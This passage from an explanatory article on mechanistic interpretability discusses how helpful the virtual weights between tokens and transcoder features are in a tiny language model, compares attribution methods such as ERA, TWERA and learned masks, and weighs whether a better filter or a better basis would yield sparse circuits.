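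Measuring helpfulness takes far more computation, because a single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Turner and colleagues estimated helpfulness for 7,765 randomly chosen weights, using a billion tokens. They found that 47.6% of the weights helped on average, about 13% had no effect and the rest hurt.

The 47.6% figure is weak evidence by itself, because random effects centred on zero would also be positive about half the time. The stronger evidence is that tens of percent of the weights remained helpful when the researchers counted only those whose confidence intervals excluded zero. The total effect of the helpful weights in the sample was also about 13 times that of the harmful ones.

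Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, and keeping 13.6% would preserve 99%. Even 2.4% is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. The estimate sums the effects of removing weights one at a time, which may differ from the effect of removing many at once.

A separate sample covered the whole range of effectiveness. The most effective weights were all helpful, and within each type of connection the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. So a very high score is good evidence that a connection matters, but a moderate score doesn't show whether it helps.

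### What carries over to larger models

The result for "IN" shows that ordinary training can produce a large connection that only does harm. Larger models probably have such connections too, because they also have more features than dimensions, and the unused weights in the 18-layer model support this. The percentages are much less likely to hold in larger models. The tiny model has only one layer, so it lacks the connections between features in different MLP layers that make up much of what researchers study in large models. Its loss was also still falling when training stopped, so further training might have changed the balance between helpful and harmful weights.

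The tiny model's lack of normalisation also matters. In most transformers the normalisation scale varies between inputs, so no fixed set of virtual weights reproduces the model exactly. Turner and colleagues say that their measures may be useful for connections to the output scores in other models, but don't scale well to other connections in the largest models. For those, they think ERA and TWERA are a better starting point. Both gave quite similar results to effectiveness in the tiny model.

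All of these measures also average over ordinary text. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* notes that an attacker can craft inputs that activate combinations of features that never occur in natural data. In the invented network, an input that activated both A and D would make the otherwise unused connection from A to C matter. Olah and colleagues suspect that safety research can mostly ignore interference weights, but say this claim needs serious scrutiny.

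### A better filter or a better basis

If poor scoring were the main obstacle, a better filter would leave a sparse circuit. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Matryoshka Attribution* on their own version of the second toy network. Their method learns a score for every weight. At each training step, it picks a random number of top-scoring weights to keep, largely suppresses the rest, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss.

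The learned scores were far better than weight size, ERA, TWERA or coactivation frequency at finding the real connections. A network that kept only the highest-scoring weights had a lower loss than the full network. Unlike removing weights one at a time, the method can also account for weights that matter only in combination. If one path adds 3 to a feature's input and another subtracts 3, removing either changes the feature, but removing both leaves it unchanged.

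However, Olah and colleagues designed the toy task to have a sparse circuit, which a filter could find. Turner and colleagues suspect that the tiny language model has no comparably sparse circuit between its tokens and features. Filtering by effectiveness already removes about as many weights as their helpfulness measurements suggest is possible, so they expect little from a better score. They are more hopeful about finding a better basis, meaning a different set of units for describing the same computation.

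Suppose 500 of a model's tokens are in capitals, and the model has learned that capital letters tend to follow capital letters. Connecting each of these tokens to every other and to itself takes $500 \times 500 = 250{,}000$ connections. Each connection helps a little, so no accurate filter would remove it. With an extra unit for "the text is in capitals", the same rule takes 500 connections into the unit and 500 out of it.

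Turner and colleagues have not found such a basis for their model, and their transcoder still contains features with several unrelated meanings. Their argument against better filters also relies mainly on scoring weights one at a time. Learned masks choose weights together and might find a smaller set that works, but Arora and colleagues tested them on virtual weights only in the toy network.
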